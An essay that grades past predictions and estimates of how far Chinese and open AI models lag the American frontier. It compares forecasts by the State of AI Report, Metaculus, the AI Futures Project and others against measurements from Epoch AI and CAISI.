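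The investment firm behind the annual *State of AI Report* makes predictions each October and grades them a year later. One of its 2025 predictions was "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" (Air Street Press, 2025). State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as correct because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web-development leaderboard, though it acknowledges that K3 did not lead overall. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had earlier said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". By that stricter rule the prediction failed, since Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

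The report's prediction that an open model would surpass o1 holds up better. R1 beat o1, but only by 0.6 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 0.9 on another mathematics test and 0.3 on a coding test. The report's 2021 prediction that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of research into human-level AI within a year was too early. The report graded it a miss in 2022, less than a year and a half before Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch AI's index.

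On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes in May 2024, after forecasters had put the chance at 83%. Another Metaculus question, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, also resolved yes, after 37 people had put the chance at 81%. Neither question was about how many months behind China would be, so we can learn little from these successes about the size of the gap.

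In the most recent forecast, analysts did not expect a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Gordon thought K3 might have reached that level months early. An unofficial calculation on Epoch AI's scale put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, several points below Fable 5, so the analysts may still be right.

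| Who | When | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | 2021 | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" within a year | It first led Epoch AI's index in February 2024 | Too early |
| dschwarz and will_aldred's forecasters | From May 2023 | 83% chance of a frontier developer in China before 2026 | Resolved yes in May 2024 | Right |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Open models struggle to compete | They stayed within months of the frontier | Wrong |
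| State of AI Report | 2024 | An open model surpasses o1 | R1 narrowly did on several tests | Right |
| TIME | November 2024 | The open lag "could shrink" with Llama 4 | It shrank on public tests, without Meta's help | Too vague to grade |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | American rivals 3–9 months behind in late 2025 | 0–2 months, by its own estimate | Too long |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | China 3–6 months behind through 2028 | Mostly 4–8 months in 2026 | Open, slightly short so far |
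| State of AI Report | October 2025 | A Chinese developer tops a major leaderboard | K3 led in web development but not overall | Depends on the rule |
| Metaculus forecasters | Before 2027 | 81% chance of a frontier Chinese model before 2027 | Resolved yes | Right |
| Analysts cited by Gordon | By July 2026 | No Chinese model at Fable's level until early 2027 | K3 came close on some tests | Open |

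### Estimates of the present gap

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that America was two or three years ahead of China. In December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in six months, which changed his estimate by about two years. By contrast, Epoch AI found that China's lag had stayed between four and 14 months since 2023.

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind in everything but was now about three months behind in some core technologies. Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within the earlier range. The three-month figure can't be tested because it covers only the technologies he had in mind.

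| Who | When | China's lag | Later or independent measurements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | May 2024 | 2–3 years | At most 14 months since 2023 | Too long |
| Schmidt | December 2024 | "Caught up" | DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind on one index | Too short, if he meant level |
| Lee | March 2025 | About 3 months in some technologies | None for the same technologies | Ungradable |
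| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3–6 months | Open models trailed by 6–10 months in hacking that year | Probably short |
| Stanford HAI | April 2026 | "Effectively closed" | CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind | Too short |
| Axios | July 2026 | American lead "gone" | K3 was about 5 months behind | Too short |
| thezvi | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | K3 was about 5 months behind | About right |

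The 2025 estimate comes from *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future. Journalists can misreport past gaps as well as current ones. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China very quickly went from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind. The figure of a few months is right, but five years is far longer than any lag in Epoch AI's record, so the article makes the change look much larger than it was.

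### Why opinion swings after a release

The first big swing followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. R1 was a good model, but thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, gives several reasons why people overrated it. DeepSeek offered it in a free app that showed the model's reasoning, which OpenAI was hiding at the time. Many people also compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the whole budget of an American company. And R1 came out just before a series of American releases that made it clear within two weeks that American companies were still ahead. thezvi puts DeepSeek about eight months behind at that point, although it had copied some important features much faster.

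thezvi lists ten later occasions when people could have declared that China had caught up, including one when an American model, GPT-5, disappointed them. Since a follower's lag grows between its releases, people who mostly discuss the gap in the week of a Chinese release see it at its smallest.

Opinion changed especially often in 2026. On 16 April, Rogelberg (2026) reported that China had nearly closed the gap, citing the Arena scores collected by Stanford HAI (2026). The same Stanford report found that the gap between open and closed models had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. On 24 April, DeepSeek released V4, which CAISI judged to be about eight months behind. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from six months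 earlier.

Kimi K3 caused the biggest stir since R1. Soon after its release on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Investors were much calmer than they had been about R1, with Google's shares falling 4.4% and Nvidia's a little over 2%.

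Moonshot's published results for K3, taken at face value, made a lag of only weeks seem plausible. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of them, and scaling01 points out that Opus 4.8 had come out just 49 days earlier. In Arena's front-end coding test, K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, which implies that users would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. But The Decoder reported that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%.

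Some observers were more cautious about K3. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thought it was closing the gap but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on benchmarks. Within a week of the launch, CAISI and its British counterpart had found K3 well behind the leaders at hacking, and by September it had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. thezvi notes that K3's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which gave people who followed the trend little reason to change their minds.

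### How well a constant lag would have done

Suppose someone had predicted at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models would stay seven months behind, only because that was the average since 2023. Going by CAISI's estimates, the prediction would have been one month too short for DeepSeek V4 Pro and one month too long for GLM-5.2. Going by scaling01's estimate, it would have been about two months too long for K3. It would have been more accurate than any of the claims that the gap had closed, without relying on a theory of chips, talent or distillation. However, this is a small test, since it covers only three models and their gaps were measured in different ways.

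A constant lag would have been a worse forecast for open models. Someone who assumed in November 2024 that they would stay a year behind would have overestimated the gap by six to eight months on public tests and by two to four months on private ones. So "several months behind" was a good general rule, but the number of months was much less certain.

### Forecasts that are still open

Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, asked its forecasters in April 2026 when an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview. Their average answer was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Nuño Sempere of Sentinel expects this if current trends continue, but thinks a shortage of chips could prevent it.

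A Chinese model could score 160 in March 2027 and still be almost 11 months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026 and scored 161.3 in Epoch AI's July table. A score of 160 would therefore not show that the gap was closing. Epoch AI also revises its scores, which could move a model above or below 160. Its revisions raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by about two points between May and July.

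In its longer forecast, the AI Futures Project expects America's lead to depend on how strictly America enforces its chip controls. If enforcement is weak, the project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If enforcement is strict, it expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond. It also thinks China would be in a strong position if AI didn't begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, when China may be making many more of its own chips.

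Recorded Future considers China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" America by 2030, but expects Chinese models to be ahead at times and in some areas. This forecast would be hard to disprove without first deciding how long a sustained lead has to last. The *State of AI Report* is more specific. It predicts that in the year to October 2027, an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading developer's closed model, and an autonomous team of AIs will outdo human-led research on new models, given equal time and computing power.

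### Why the record would not cover automated research

If the second of these predictions came true, the record of the lag would be a poor guide to the future. Followers have stayed several months behind during years when people directed most of the research and leaders sold most of their best models. The AI Futures Project estimates that if AI multiplied the number of excellent researchers by 1,000, progress would become only 25 times as fast, because experiments would still need chips. At that pace, a three-month lag would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. *AI 2027* therefore treats the American lead as potentially decisive even though it predicts a fairly steady lag for China.

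It's also unclear whether the lag in time or the gap in capability tends to stay constant, because the pace of progress hasn't changed enough to distinguish the two clearly. AISI measured a fall in open models' lag in hacking between 2025 and 2026, but thezvi thinks the capability gap stayed about the same, because "the months are denser now". If progress became 25 times as fast and the capability gap stayed constant, a five-month lag would shrink to about six days.

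It is unclear whether followers' research would speed up enough to keep the gap constant. Moonshot has shown K3 writing a compiler for graphics chips and designing a small chip in one 48-hour run. Clark calls this suggestive, but notes that Moonshot doesn't mention using any of it to train K3.
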